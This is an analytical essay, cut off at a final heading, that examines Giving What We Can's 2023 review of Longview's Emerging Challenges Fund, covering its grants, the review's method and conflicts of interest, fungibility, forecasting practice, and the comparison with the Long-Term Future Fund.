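# Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation of Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

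## The fund, the reviewers and how the review was done

In November 2023 Giving What We Can (GWWC), an organisation that promotes effective giving and advises donors on where to give, published a review of the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) by its researcher Michael Townsend. The fund pooled donations from the public and passed them to organisations working to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, chose the grants. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) recommended the fund as "top-rated" and announced that GWWC would give it half the budget of its new Risks and Resilience Fund, a pooled fund that GWWC allocates according to its reviews. The other half would go to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a public fund in the same field run by EA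 Funds.

Townsend reached this recommendation quickly, with partial access to Longview's files, and about a fund that GWWC itself had started.

### The fund and its first nine grants

GWWC runs the 10% Pledge, a promise to give at least a tenth of one's income. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, 10,000 people have taken it. Longview serves a much smaller and richer group of donors. Natalie Cargill founded it in 2018, according to Longview Philanthropy, and its staff advise philanthropists, connect them with experts, and research and recommend grants.

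Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can launched the fund on 11 August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund, with a post by Townsend, Dhaliwal and Harris (2022), *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. The two organisations expected it to become much more mainstream, not least because the philosopher Will MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* was about to appear, and they wanted to offer new sympathisers something simple to do. In the best case, they wrote, the fund might follow the path of GiveWell, the global health evaluator, which moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

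The fund's distinguishing feature was legibility, meaning how easily a wide range of donors can understand the case for a grant. The LTFF already made small and medium grants to individuals and young organisations, often for work that means little to someone new to the field. The new fund would support larger organisations whose case most interested donors could follow, or organisations that gain from having many small backers. GWWC asked Longview to pick the grants because of its reputation among effective-giving organisations and because its aims fitted. One commenter on the launch post suspected that the best opportunities might not be legible enough to qualify. Townsend, answering for GWWC, said that Longview could refer those to other funders.

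The launch post also acknowledged fungibility, the extent to which a donation replaces money that another funder would have given to the same project. If the fund gives $100,000 to a group that the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy would otherwise have paid for, the donation in effect funds whatever Open Philanthropy does with the $100,000 it saves. The founders expected this to happen often in the early years. They thought it harmless for donors who share the other funders' values, and advised others to think carefully before giving.

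GWWC wrote the fund's first two grant reports, *Longtermism Fund* (2022) for December 2022 and *Longtermism Fund* (2023) for August 2023. They list nine grants.

| Round | Recipient | Main use of the money | Area | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence | Graduate students, affiliated researchers, infrastructure | AI | $70,000 |
| December 2022 | SecureBio | Scientists, an air sanitisation trial, a policy unit | Biosecurity | $60,000 |
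| December 2022 | Rethink Priorities, General Longtermism Team | Researchers and research support | General | $30,000 |
| December 2022 | Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear policy work and fellowships | Nuclear | $15,000 |
| August 2023 | ARC Evals (now METR) | Staff to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities | AI | $220,000 |
| August 2023 | Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, Harvard University | Computing and students for research on how AI systems work inside | AI | $110,000 |
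| August 2023 | Nuclear Threat Initiative, biosecurity programme | A workshop on discouraging state bioweapons programmes | Biosecurity | $100,000 |
| August 2023 | Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | A director of research and administration | Biosecurity | $80,000 |
| August 2023 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Workshops on how conflicts escalate to nuclear war | Nuclear | $52,000 |

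The first round came to $175,000 and the second to $562,000, for a total of $737,000. AI received $400,000 (54%), biosecurity $240,000 (33%) and nuclear risk $67,000 (9%). The remaining $30,000 went to Rethink Priorities for research across several risks. GWWC explained in the first report that the fund spread its money deliberately, because even expert grantmakers could not tell which risk the next dollar would reduce most cheaply. The fund would therefore fund work on several risks until one proved a clearly and persistently better use of money.

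Longview did little research for the fund alone. Its staff looked for good grants for all their donors, then picked those within the fund's scope. So the reviewers had a short record to judge in 2023, and the fund had made its first grants only that January.

### Why GWWC began to evaluate evaluators

GWWC relies on evaluators instead of assessing charities itself. It uses "evaluator" to mean any organisation that recommends charities or makes grants on donors' behalf. GWWC acknowledges that until 2023 it chose evaluators by their public reputation and by whether their stated approach suited its donors.

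Giving What We Can's research plan, *Evaluating the evaluators* (November 2022), counted more than 40 organisations and projects in public effective giving. More than 25 of them only raised money and had no research capacity, and they relied mainly on three evaluators: GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Founders Pledge. Nobody independent was checking the evaluators, and GWWC proposed to do it with a research team of two.

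A reader of the plan asked who would evaluate GWWC, and whether the chain of evaluators would ever end. GWWC replied that each layer of checking has to be justified. It argued that a second layer was now justified because donors had almost no information to help them choose between evaluators, but that a third would be premature while at most one organisation was working on the second. This is reasonable, but it leaves donors relying on GWWC's own account of how well it evaluated the evaluators.

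Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) lists the six evaluators in GWWC's first round, two in each of three fields: GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute in global health and wellbeing, Animal Charity Evaluators and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund in animal welfare, and the LTFF and Longview's fund in catastrophic risk. GWWC decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations for the time being, and it stopped its review of the Happier Lives Institute early because finishing it did not seem worthwhile.

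GWWC evaluated Longview's fund partly because other organisations wanted to know about it. It had asked 16 fundraising organisations which evaluator they did not yet follow but would consider following after a favourable review. Six named Longview, and only the Happier Lives Institute was named more often. (GWWC later told a reader that some of the 16 did not agree to be identified.) These answers show demand for a verdict on Longview as a whole, which is broader than the fund. GWWC also already recommended the fund, thought it might be the best option for donors worried about catastrophic risks, and considered it a natural recipient for the Risks and Resilience Fund, since both aimed to suit a wide range of donors.

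Selection mattered because GWWC later dropped recommendations that relied on evaluators it had not examined. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund lost its recommendation for this reason, according to GWWC's *Founders Pledge* page. When someone asked why that fund had not made the list, GWWC's researchers answered that their donors had given most to the LTFF and that Longview had come out near the top of the survey.

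### The method

All six reviews followed roughly the same process. The researchers based their first requests for information on a general list of questions, drawn up before they looked into any evaluator. The questions covered whom the evaluator hopes to benefit, whether it really seeks the highest-impact opportunities, how it combines evidence, what staff and expertise it has, which incentives could distort its judgement and how candidly it reports.

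The researchers used the answers to identify what they called cruxes, the questions that would settle whether to rely on the evaluator. For Longview, they cared most about the quality of its grantmaking process, the cost-effectiveness of the fund's past grants, and how the fund compared with the LTFF. They sent the cruxes to each evaluator for comment and sometimes changed them in response. They then investigated, sharing their provisional thinking as they went, until they felt able to justify a decision. Outside reviewers read a draft at the end.

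GWWC gave up comprehensiveness and uniformity to make the reviews useful, transparent and justifiable, and it did not use a common scorecard. It consulted the evaluators because its researchers depended on them for information and wanted to help them improve, but this also gave each evaluator some say in how it was reviewed.

The standard for a recommendation changed. At first GWWC asked whether an evaluator reliably picked the most cost-effective opportunities, on some plausible set of values. Outside reviewers objected that no evaluator could claim that much. GWWC replied that it had meant only that none of the other options it had evaluated looked clearly better in advance. Cost-effectiveness here is marginal, meaning the good done by one more dollar given now rather than the average over all dollars given. Under this weaker standard, a fund can qualify without anyone having estimated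 what its grants achieve, and the result depends heavily on which alternatives GWWC had looked at.

### What the reviewers saw

The public material was thin: Longview's website and the fund's own communications. The private material, all of which came from Longview, was more substantial.

Townsend had some private information about every grant the fund made. For several, he saw almost all of Longview's internal case. For the rest, he saw what Longview had told donors, which generally left out some of the considerations that staff had weighed. Internal files can show whether anyone argued against a decision, whereas documents written for donors explain it after it has been made.

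He also had partial to full access to the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or grant investigations, with follow-up documents for several. These were relevant because of fungibility: if a gift to the fund frees money for Longview's other grants, the gift's value depends partly on how good those grants are. Townsend does not say who picked the six or on what basis, so readers cannot tell how typical they were.

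The last group of documents concerned procedure: the questionnaires Longview sends to grantees, its internal description of the grants process, an annotated list of its advisers and contacts, and high-level accounts of its practice. These showed how Longview intended to work, but only the grant files could show whether it did. Townsend drew a favourable conclusion from the procedural documents and the grant files together.

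Because of confidentiality, Longview anonymised key considerations in some of the files it shared with GWWC, and GWWC could not publish the details of individual grants. Townsend concedes that readers must therefore take much of GWWC's judgement on trust.

GWWC spent an average of about ten researcher-days on each evaluator, or one working week for two people, and much of that went to planning, internal discussion and correspondence. If half of that time went into direct evaluation, the reviewers would have had at most a third of a day for each of the nine fund grants and six others, since they also had to read the procedural documents and compare the fund with the LTFF. They could check whether Longview's reasoning was coherent, but they could hardly have investigated the grantees afresh.

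Townsend and GWWC's research director, Sjir Hoeijmakers, who contributed extensively, had some experience of grantmaking on catastrophic risks but no deep knowledge across the field. The field is also hard to judge because experts often disagree about whether a given grant does good or harm, much of the work is new, and there are no agreed measures of success. GWWC asked outside experts only to comment on the draft, after it had chosen its questions and evidence. Townsend wrote that he would like to consult them earlier next time.

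He thanks three of them: Matt Lerner, Tom Barnes and Joshua Monrad. Lerner and Barnes worked at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving and ran the rival Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. According to Founders Pledge, Lerner had led its research team since 2021. Monrad came from Effective Giving, an Amsterdam adviser and grantmaker. He was its biosecurity programme officer, and it allocated more than $30 million in 2021, mostly to biosecurity, according to one of its job advertisements (Effective Giving, 2022).

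These people knew what a good grant file looks like, which is the main strength of their involvement. They were also close to the subject. Founders Pledge competed with Longview's fund for donors, and GWWC intended to evaluate Founders Pledge the following year. Hoeijmakers had been a senior researcher at Founders Pledge until he joined GWWC in 2022. None of this is evidence that anyone softened a comment, and a competitor has some reason to be severe. But all three worked within the same small circle of funders and were likely to share its assumptions about which risks matter and how to give. Townsend thanks them for feedback on a draft. He does not say that they saw the confidential files, and he says that the views in the report are GWWC's own.

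### The conflict of interest

GWWC had proposed the fund, recruited Longview to run the grantmaking, written the launch copy and both grant reports, and recommended the fund to its donors. An unfavourable review would therefore have reflected badly on GWWC's own judgement. Townsend declares most of this on the first page of the evaluation and returns to it twice. He presents the conflict of interest as GWWC's, though, and these passages do not mention that he helped write the launch post and had answered the fund's early critics.

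The two organisations also shared a legal parent. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) covers GWWC, Longview and EA Funds as projects of a single British charity, whose trustees left daily operations to its chief executive and the projects' directors. Longview became independent on 1 February 2024, about two months after the review. Because EA Funds ran the LTFF, this tie gave GWWC no reason to favour either Longview's fund or the LTFF over the other. However, both of the catastrophic-risk funds that GWWC examined and then recommended were run by projects of its own parent charity, while the Founders Pledge fund it left for later was not.

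Partway through the review, GWWC gave up its role in the fund. Longview took full ownership and responsibility for the grant reports, and the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, but the grantmaking did not change. According to its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page, GWWC made the change to reach "a more impartial decision" on whether to recommend the fund. It wrote to past donors about the change on 28 November 2023.

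The step solved one problem, because GWWC would no longer be publicising a fund while telling donors, as a supposedly neutral judge, how good it was. But it came late, and while the fund's future was undecided, the reviewers did not know whether they were evaluating Longview as a whole, Longview as a grantmaker or only the fund. Townsend calls GWWC's slowness to settle this a mistake.

Some of the public evidence under review still came from reports that GWWC had written, which Townsend criticises for leaving out the case against each grant. One of his reasons for recommending the fund is that it fits the aims of the Risks and Resilience Fund, but GWWC had asked for that fit when it set the fund up. He repeats the warning about the conflict of interest there and still counts the fit in the fund's favour. That is fair when judging whether the fund suits GWWC's donors, but the fit isn't evidence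 of how much good the grants do.

It is also unclear how separate the two roles were. According to GWWC's grant reports, Longview was responsible for research and grantmaking, and GWWC for communications. But Longview, looking back on the partnership, writes that it recommended the fund's grants "with input from the Giving What We Can research team". It does not say what the input was or when GWWC gave it. If that input affected the choice of the first nine grants, the reviewers were evaluating decisions their own team had helped make.

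## What Longview's documents and grant files showed

### Why the reviewers looked beyond the fund

Townsend looked at Longview's other grants partly because the fund was new, but mostly because he expected many of the fund's grants to be fungible, replacing money that philanthropists Longview advised or unrelated funders would otherwise have given.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that another funder would have covered a share p of a grant. The value of a donation is then:

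value = (1 − p) × (marginal value of the grantee's work) + p × (value of what the other funder supports instead)

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. They assume that the grantee does 10 units of good with each extra $1,000.

| Good done per $1,000 by what the other funder supports instead | Value of the donation if p = 0.2 | Value of the donation if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
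| 6 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 11.6 |

If p is 0.2, the donation achieves roughly what the grantee does, whoever the other funder is. If p is 0.8, the result ranges from 3.6 to 11.6, depending mostly on what the other funder supports next. Someone who gives to a highly fungible fund is therefore relying mainly on other funders' judgement. Displacement can even be welcome, as in the bottom row, where the other funder has a better use for the money.

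For this reason the reviewers also asked how well Longview coordinated with other funders. If the displaced money belongs to a philanthropist whom Longview advises, it may well go to another Longview recommendation, and files on Longview's other grants are the right evidence. If it belongs to Open Philanthropy, those files are little help in finding where it goes next. When discussing an animal charity, Giving What We Can acknowledged that it had not directly evaluated Open Philanthropy. Townsend does not estimate p or say how the displaced money divides between Longview's clients and everyone else, so the review covers an unknown part of the second term.

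At the fund's launch, Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can had given another reason not to worry, arguing that plenty of good work fell just short of what funders could afford, so extra money anywhere would allow more of it to be funded. Their example was the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had accepted only 4% of applications in its 2022 round. A low acceptance rate shows that many people wanted money, but it is little guide to how good the next project in line was, which is the figure required for the formula.

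### How Longview found and chose grants

Longview publishes an outline of its process, *Our Grantmaking Principles*. In 2025 it listed the same five principles that Townsend named in 2023, so the process had probably not changed much. The principles include impartiality between present and future people and "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

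Longview's staff first look for problems that are important, neglected and open to quick progress, and then for the parts of each problem where money would help most. They draw up a longlist of projects from their own research and their network of experts, and investigate the most promising in two stages. In the first stage they ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which premises the case for it depends on, and what would happen without Longview's money. They also ask how competent the key people are, what similar work has achieved, why the grant might fail and what harm it might do. In the second stage they settle the open questions and the budget and make concrete predictions. Longview recommends a grant only if at least two team members consider the opportunity exceptional.

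Townsend describes a step that the public outline leaves out, in which Longview ranked its candidates roughly and informally against each other and funded from the top. Longview also considered whether to save the money for later or pass an opportunity to another funder. He thought this was better than judging each grant on its own, and it is, because a grant that looks good alone may still be worse than another candidate.

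Townsend was most impressed by Longview's network, which was larger and more actively used than he had expected. Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy* says the network includes over 100 people in philanthropy, academia and industry. Townsend saw the internal list of advisers, a list of projects that Longview had helped develop with early funding or advice on their scope, and one case where it had been closely involved in funding the creation of a new organisation.

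The fund depended on this network more than most funds would. It took no applications when it started, so a project had no obvious way in unless Longview's researchers or their contacts noticed it. The advisers also had to supply expertise. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that none of the listed fund managers seemed to have much background in AI or biosecurity, and that AI grants can be "gnarly to evaluate". The founders replied that people with relevant expertise, including staff at other funders, would heavily inform the grants in those areas. AI and biosecurity received 87% of the money in the first two rounds.

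In many of the grant files, Townsend found advisers arguing for and against particular decisions. He also thought Longview's own staff could generally follow the technical details. This is decent evidence that Longview used its network to scrutinize potential grants as well as to find them, but weaker evidence that the advice was right, which GWWC was in no position to judge.

Much of the investigation template is devoted to a theory of change, an account of how the money is supposed to lead to the intended result. Townsend found these accounts clear in the cases he saw. They often came with a discussion of possible harms, a critical reading of the grantee's own impact evaluation, and advisers' views on how well the team was doing. Longview's staff also marked which considerations had mattered most and, when they went ahead with a grant, explained why the case for it was stronger than the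 case against. Townsend valued this highly because he thought a list of considerations has almost no value until someone uses it to reach a decision.

Townsend saw less of how Longview coordinated with other funders. The files referred to times when Longview and another funder had agreed to support the same project and worked out the amounts together, and times when they had shared internal reasoning. Townsend calls this a large amount of indirect evidence, and he was confident that Longview was in direct contact with other funders and thoughtful about it. But he warns that he had not checked any detailed example. That is a substantial gap, because the fund's value may lie mostly in what other funders do next. A conversation with one of those funders might have narrowed it.

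GWWC had even less evidence about rejections. It saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then did not fund. One of GWWC's starting questions is how often an evaluator turns down a charity after seriously investigating it, and one case is not enough to answer that.

A sample of approved grants shows little about how well a grantmaker chooses between proposals. Two grantmakers might each consider 20 proposals, eight of them excellent, and one might fund only those eight while the other funds all 20. A reviewer who read six files on excellent grants from each would find equally sound reasoning in both sets and would not learn that the second grantmaker rejected nothing. Proposals close to the line between funding and rejection are much more revealing, and an extra dollar is likely to fund one of them. In the same round of reviews, GWWC based its recommendation of EA Funds'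 Animal Welfare Fund partly on the quality of that fund's recent marginal grants. The Long-Term Future Fund has published analyses of its marginal grants and anonymised descriptions of proposals it narrowly rejected. Townsend reports nothing comparable for Longview.

### Two grants in detail

An outsider can occasionally use the files on individual grants to check a result as well as the reasoning. Townsend describes two grants at length without naming the recipients.

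He checked the first, a grant from the fund itself, in some depth. Another funder had referred the project to Longview, and there were apparently good reasons, which he could not disclose, for the fund to be the one to pay. Longview consulted two independent advisers, "arguably, some of the most qualified people we could have thought of". It also discussed the case for the grant with the project's previous funder, which had technical expertise. The file contained very positive references on the people involved and a careful account of what would happen without the grant. Longview had planned how to follow up and made some of the funding conditional on first-year performance.

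Townsend looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no significant ones. He agreed that the grant was plausibly highly cost-effective. But the work was in a technical area in which GWWC's researchers had no direct experience, so they relied on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. They could confirm only that the conclusion followed from the premises, and the file would have been just as convincing if the advisers were wrong about, say, whether the technical approach could work.

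That limit applies to much of the field, and the conditional funding is a sensible response because Longview can stop paying if the first year goes badly. The referral is also a good sign, since it is the only described case in which another funder visibly handed over a project, and it came with a reason why Longview should take it.

The second grant was several years old, and Longview had made it outside the fund. GWWC's researchers knew the grantee, felt able to judge the reasoning themselves, and could look up what the project had since done.

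Several impact-minded funders wanted to support this grantee. Each funder in that position would prefer that somebody else paid, so each has a reason to wait, and the project may end up short of money even though they all think it worth funding. Longview calculated how much to recommend using a method meant to avoid this problem. It redacted the calculation in the copy that GWWC saw, so Townsend could confirm the method's purpose but not whether it worked.

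The file also covered possible conflicts of interest, the grantee's own impact evaluation in reasonable depth, and the case against the grant, including possible harms and reasons the grantee might not repeat its past success. Townsend found the section on the track records of the people Longview was backing unbalanced because it included no criticism of any of them. He agreed that the records were good, but took this absence as a sign that Longview had not been entirely even-handed.

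Longview had made concrete forecasts about key measures of this grantee's performance over the years following the grant, and had described what failure might look like. It later wrote at least two follow-up documents, but they did not include a comprehensive check of the forecasts. GWWC made this check using public information and found that the grantee had performed at least as well as the forecasts implied.

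This is the only place in the evaluation where the reviewers describe comparing a Longview prediction with what happened. It is evidence in Longview's favour, because the prediction was specific enough to be wrong and was not too optimistic. But one success should change a reader's view only a little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Longview's grants meet their forecasts 90% of the time or 50% of the time. After one success, the probability that the 90% rate is correct rises from 50% to 64%. The change should be smaller still if this grant was chosen because it had gone well, and Townsend does not explain how it was chosen.

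It is also unclear how much Longview's money added, because several funders were interested and the grantee might have achieved the same results without Longview. Under hits-based giving, most of a portfolio's value comes from a few exceptional grants, so one grant that does about as well as expected is little evidence of whether the portfolio contains any. Townsend wanted to look at more of the fund's best past grants in a future evaluation. That would help show whether any were exceptional, but a reviewer who studied only the best grants would again learn nothing about the ones that failed.

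GWWC assessed several other grants, from the fund and from Longview's wider work, and formed a "very positive impression" of the process and of the good the grants could be expected to do. Townsend describes these grants only in general terms. His favourable view of results is therefore based mainly on the quality of the arguments in the files, and also on one checked outcome.

### Uneven investigations and no fixed bar

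Some investigations were less thorough than these two. In at least one, Longview had barely discussed how large the grant should be. The amount of written reasoning varied widely between grants, and Townsend could not tell whether Longview had investigated some of them less or had shared less. He did not count this firmly against Longview, because the larger grants tended to have longer write-ups. That seems right, because a $15,000 grant does not need as many staff hours as a $220,000 one.

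Longview's handling of forecasts is a more serious fault. Forecasts were an optional part of an investigation, and Longview told GWWC that it now checked them only when it renewed a grant. Disappointing projects are less likely to come up for renewal, so a record built from renewals will tend to make Longview's judgement look better than it is. It will also leave out the failures that staff could learn most from.

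Longview Philanthropy describes a more orderly process in its public outline than Townsend observed. According to the outline, reports to philanthropists include quantitative predictions, and regular check-ins cover how each grant has performed against expectations. Longview may have tightened its practice after the review, or the outline may describe what staff intended but did not always do. Townsend's observations are the better guide to Longview's practice in 2023.

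He also saw a design problem in Longview's grantmaking, which had no standard measure of how much good a grant would do and no defined bar that a grant had to clear. Several other evaluators in the round, including the LTFF, had both and used them to keep their decisions consistent.

Longview defended its approach by saying that staff would have to spend time devising the measure, setting the bar, and moving it whenever the fund's reserves or the expected supply of good projects changed. They could use that time to find more grants or investigate them better. Longview also said it made few enough grants to keep track of how the options compared, so it could rank them and decide case by case where to stop. It would reconsider if the number of grants grew too large for this. Townsend was persuaded that this might be the right decision for Longview. In a public question session that November,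 his colleagues at Giving What We Can similarly wrote that metrics can force more precision than the evidence supports, and that a more subjective approach is sometimes more sensible.

The reply is convincing about workload, since the fund had made only nine grants in two rounds, but less convincing about consistency. The top-ranked proposal may still be too weak to fund, so a grantmaker also needs a minimum standard. Longview must have had one, because it considered saving money for later, which only makes sense if the best current option falls below some standard. Its staff kept that standard in their heads, so it could change from year to year without anyone noticing, and GWWC could not inspect it.

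GWWC was stricter with Animal Charity Evaluators. It declined to rely on that group's charity recommendations because the process behind them did not measure marginal cost-effectiveness well enough, yet Longview had no common measure of it either. The difference is defensible, since Longview's template does ask about cost-effectiveness and about what would happen without the grant, and GWWC had found other options it could recommend in animal welfare. But it means Longview passed largely because the reviewers thought its staff reasoned well.

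### Public reports without the case against

In almost every case where Townsend could see the internal reasoning, Longview had considered possible harms or the case against the grant. The fund's public reports included none of this. He put much of the blame on GWWC, which wrote them. He still thought the reports contained useful information about the grantees, and that the quotations from Longview generally summed up its internal view well. But the reports were of limited use to a donor who wanted to understand how Longview had reached its decisions.

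The omission is awkward for this fund in particular because its founders had promised to put more emphasis than the LTFF on explaining the reasoning behind each grant to people with little background. Readers who see only the reasons in favour can understand what a project does, but not why a sensible person might have declined to fund it. Longview says it gives the large donors it advises the best case against each grant, but the fund's public donors, for whom the fund was meant to be legible, got a more one-sided account. Townsend recommended that Longview write more even-handed reports now that it had taken them over.

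Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where GWWC had announced its evaluations, raised the same point. He asked the reviewers whether the Animal Welfare Fund, the LTFF and Longview's fund should publish more of the rationale for their grants. He noted that Longview's fund already published a few paragraphs on each grant, and said that if its internal process was as solid as GWWC had found, it could perhaps share more with little extra work. GWWC answered his separate question about its survey of fundraising organisations. By July 2026, nobody had replied under the announcement to his question about grant rationales, and GWWC had not addressed it in its question session.

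Grilo later put the request to grantmakers more widely. *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy’s large grants* (Grilo, 2024) covers Open Philanthropy's largest grant in each of 30 areas. The grants averaged $14.2 million, and 23 of the 30 write-ups had a main text of one paragraph. Grilo judged Longview's write-ups to be about as long as Open Philanthropy's and encouraged Longview, among others, to write more.

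In the replies, one commenter predicted that readers would find errors in any detailed analysis that was published, treat them as proof of incompetence and demand answers that took staff away from better work. Others pointed to GiveWell, which publishes its calculations, revises them when critics find mistakes and has kept its reputation. Another noted that a funder could publish more than one paragraph without releasing its full internal file. Linch, who worked at EA Funds, objected that the LTFF made about 200 grants a year and could not write at length about each.

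That last objection hardly applies to Longview. It had told GWWC that it made few enough grants to compare them without a formal bar, so writing a page on each should also be manageable. Confidentiality is a better reason to publish less, because candid references on named people should stay private and some of the work involved sensitive information. But Longview could usually explain briefly what its main doubts about a project were, and why it funded the project anyway, without revealing either. Its 2024 report on the fund did provide somewhat more, covering each new project's theory of change and its host organisation's track record, along with updates on the previous year's grants.

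## The comparison with the Long-Term Future Fund and the decision to recommend both

Townsend gives four reasons for recommending the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF):

1. Longview's process is suited to making highly cost-effective grants, including by coordinating with other funders.
2. The resulting grants seem plausibly highly cost-effective.
3. The fund's structure and scope suit a wide variety of donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks.
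4. GWWC knows of no clearly better way for donors to reduce those risks.

Longview's files supported the claim about process well and the claim about grants less well. But even if both claims are true, they show only that the fund is good, and GWWC wanted to tell donors where their money would do the most good. To do that, it had to compare the fund with alternatives, so much of the argument depends on what GWWC knew about them.

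### A structure that GWWC had asked for

The claim about structure concerns two of the fund's rules, that grants should be legible and that the fund should support work on several risks. Townsend counts both in the fund's favour because GWWC wanted its Risks and Resilience Fund to be a default choice for people with differing values. Donors who worry about pandemics and donors who worry about AI can both accept a fund that supports work on each.

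Townsend also admits that both rules can reduce cost-effectiveness. A grantmaker limited to projects that are easy to explain will sometimes have to pass over a better one, and one that must support several causes cannot put all its money into the best cause. He therefore says the fund is not ideal for donors who expect obscure projects to do more good, or who strongly believe that one risk offers the best use of the next dollar.

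Nobody has estimated how much good the rules prevent the fund from doing. In the comments on the launch post by Townsend and colleagues, Townsend gave two reasons for optimism. The first was that some organisations would rather have many small backers than one rich one, so a legible fund might help them more than another funder could. The second was that he had looked through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, and thought a significant share of their money in this field went to work the new fund could support. This suggests the fund would not run out of projects, but not that those projects were as good as the ones it had to leave out. A commenter from EA Funds added that excellent but illegible projects already had good options in the LTFF and a regranting programme financed by FTX, which collapsed three months later.

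This part of the case is also somewhat circular. GWWC started the ECF as a default for a wide range of donors, later gave its own pooled fund almost the same purpose, and then credited the ECF with fitting that purpose, so it was almost bound to find a fit. The two purposes did differ slightly, since the founders wanted to improve the long-term future and the pooled fund was for reducing catastrophic risks, but Townsend argues that most current work on the long-term future is about those risks anyway. He replies to the circularity concern that having been created with very similar goals is still generally a point in the ECF's favour, which is true for donors who share those goals.

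The LTFF received the other half of the pooled fund without meeting the same requirement. When the ECF launched, its founders described the LTFF as excellent for donors with a lot of background knowledge, but said it did not try to be accessible to the wider public. Accessibility was not among GWWC's main reasons for recommending the LTFF either. So either a default fund for ordinary donors needs legible grants and the LTFF was a strange recipient, or it doesn't need them and legibility adds little to the case for the ECF.

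### How demanding the test was

When outside reviewers called GWWC's original standard too demanding, GWWC replied that the wording had been confusing. It said it had meant only that no other option it had evaluated looked clearly better in advance.

In GWWC's question session, a reader noted that some evaluators look for the single best use of a donation while others offer a longer list of good charities, and asked which standard GWWC was applying. GWWC answered that it wanted the best recommendations, which could make its test easier to pass as well as harder. An evaluator might pass without particularly impressing the reviewers if nothing better was available. If a field had only one evaluator, that evaluator might need only to be good enough that, on some sufficiently plausible set of values, giving through it beat giving to the best evaluator in another field.

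Townsend was impressed by Longview, so the ECF did not need this allowance. But the test has another weakness. When results are hard to measure, as they are in this field, it is hard to show that any alternative is *clearly* better, which favors whatever GWWC already recommends.

GWWC treated the Happier Lives Institute, which recommends charities by their effect on people's wellbeing, differently. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), it declined to rely on the institute because it could not confidently conclude that the institute's process reliably found opportunities at least as good as GiveWell's, though it accepted that the institute's charities might be better. GWWC was also uncertain how the ECF and the LTFF compared, but in that case it recommended both. It had some justification for the difference, since GiveWell was already a strong option and catastrophic risk had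 no equivalent. Still, a donor who sees the same recommendation in both fields could easily miss the difference.

### The alternatives GWWC considered

Townsend lists Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund as other funders in the field. As he understood it, Manifund was the only one of these through which regular donors could give. It is a platform where people can support projects directly or give money to individuals who choose grants for them. He did not consider it an expert evaluator.

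Donors could also have given directly to an organisation such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative, but GWWC does not assess individual charities. It made one exception that year, recommending The Humane League's corporate campaigns for chicken welfare based on other organisations' work. Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended the group, Founders Pledge and Rethink Priorities had published studies of such campaigns, and Open Philanthropy had confirmed that the group could use more money well. Townsend describes no similar attempt to find a single charity working on catastrophic risks.

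The most important omission was Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Giving What We Can had decided to examine exactly two evaluators in each field so that it could compare them and still have enough time for each, which the fundraising organisations it surveyed also preferred. It then chose the evaluators based on its donors' habits and the survey. This was sensible with so little time, but it gave no reason to think the Founders Pledge fund was worse.

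Townsend acknowledges the gap and says that examining the fund might change his view of both the ECF and the LTFF. He hoped GWWC would do it in 2024. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covered Founders Pledge's global health fund instead, and the 2025 round covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute.

The omitted fund probably differed noticeably from both recommended funds. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* makes easing competition between great powers central to the fund's strategy, and the fund's grantees that year included several groups working on diplomatic channels. Its grants may have been different in 2023. But a donor who thought war between great powers was the main danger could reasonably have preferred this fund, and GWWC could not tell that donor whether the preference was sound.

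In practice, "no clearly better alternative" meant that GWWC had examined two funds and found neither clearly better than the other. Part of Townsend's stated reason for recommending the ECF is that GWWC had not yet looked into every option. That explains why he could not name anything better, but it shouldn't make anyone more confident in the fund.

### What GWWC found at the LTFF

Giving What We Can reviewed the LTFF favourably for different reasons. It found that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. It also thought the LTFF could use much more money, which made a donation more likely to be cost-effective.

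The LTFF was trying to raise that money at the time. EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* sought about $2.7 million for the LTFF over six months, more than three times what the ECF had granted in its first two rounds. In it, EA Funds also described itself as the largest funder of small projects in the field.

GWWC wanted the LTFF to improve the quantity, diversity and quality of the reasoning it recorded for its grants, and to answer applicants faster. It attributed both shortcomings mainly to a large increase in applications, which the fund had struggled to find the staff time to handle.

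One of the LTFF's managers describes the strain on the fund in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. In mid-2020 the fund had five managers, who handled about 50 applications in each of three yearly rounds and gave away about $1.35 million a year. The manager counted 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days, but the mean across the fund's history was 54 days, presumably because a few applicants had waited a very long time. The manager thought the fund had become unreliable for applicants with urgent deadlines, but had no particular reason to think its grants had got worse.

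That last judgement comes from someone who helped choose the grants, so it is only weak evidence. The slow responses could also have affected quality indirectly if good applicants with other options gave up waiting.

### How the two funds differed

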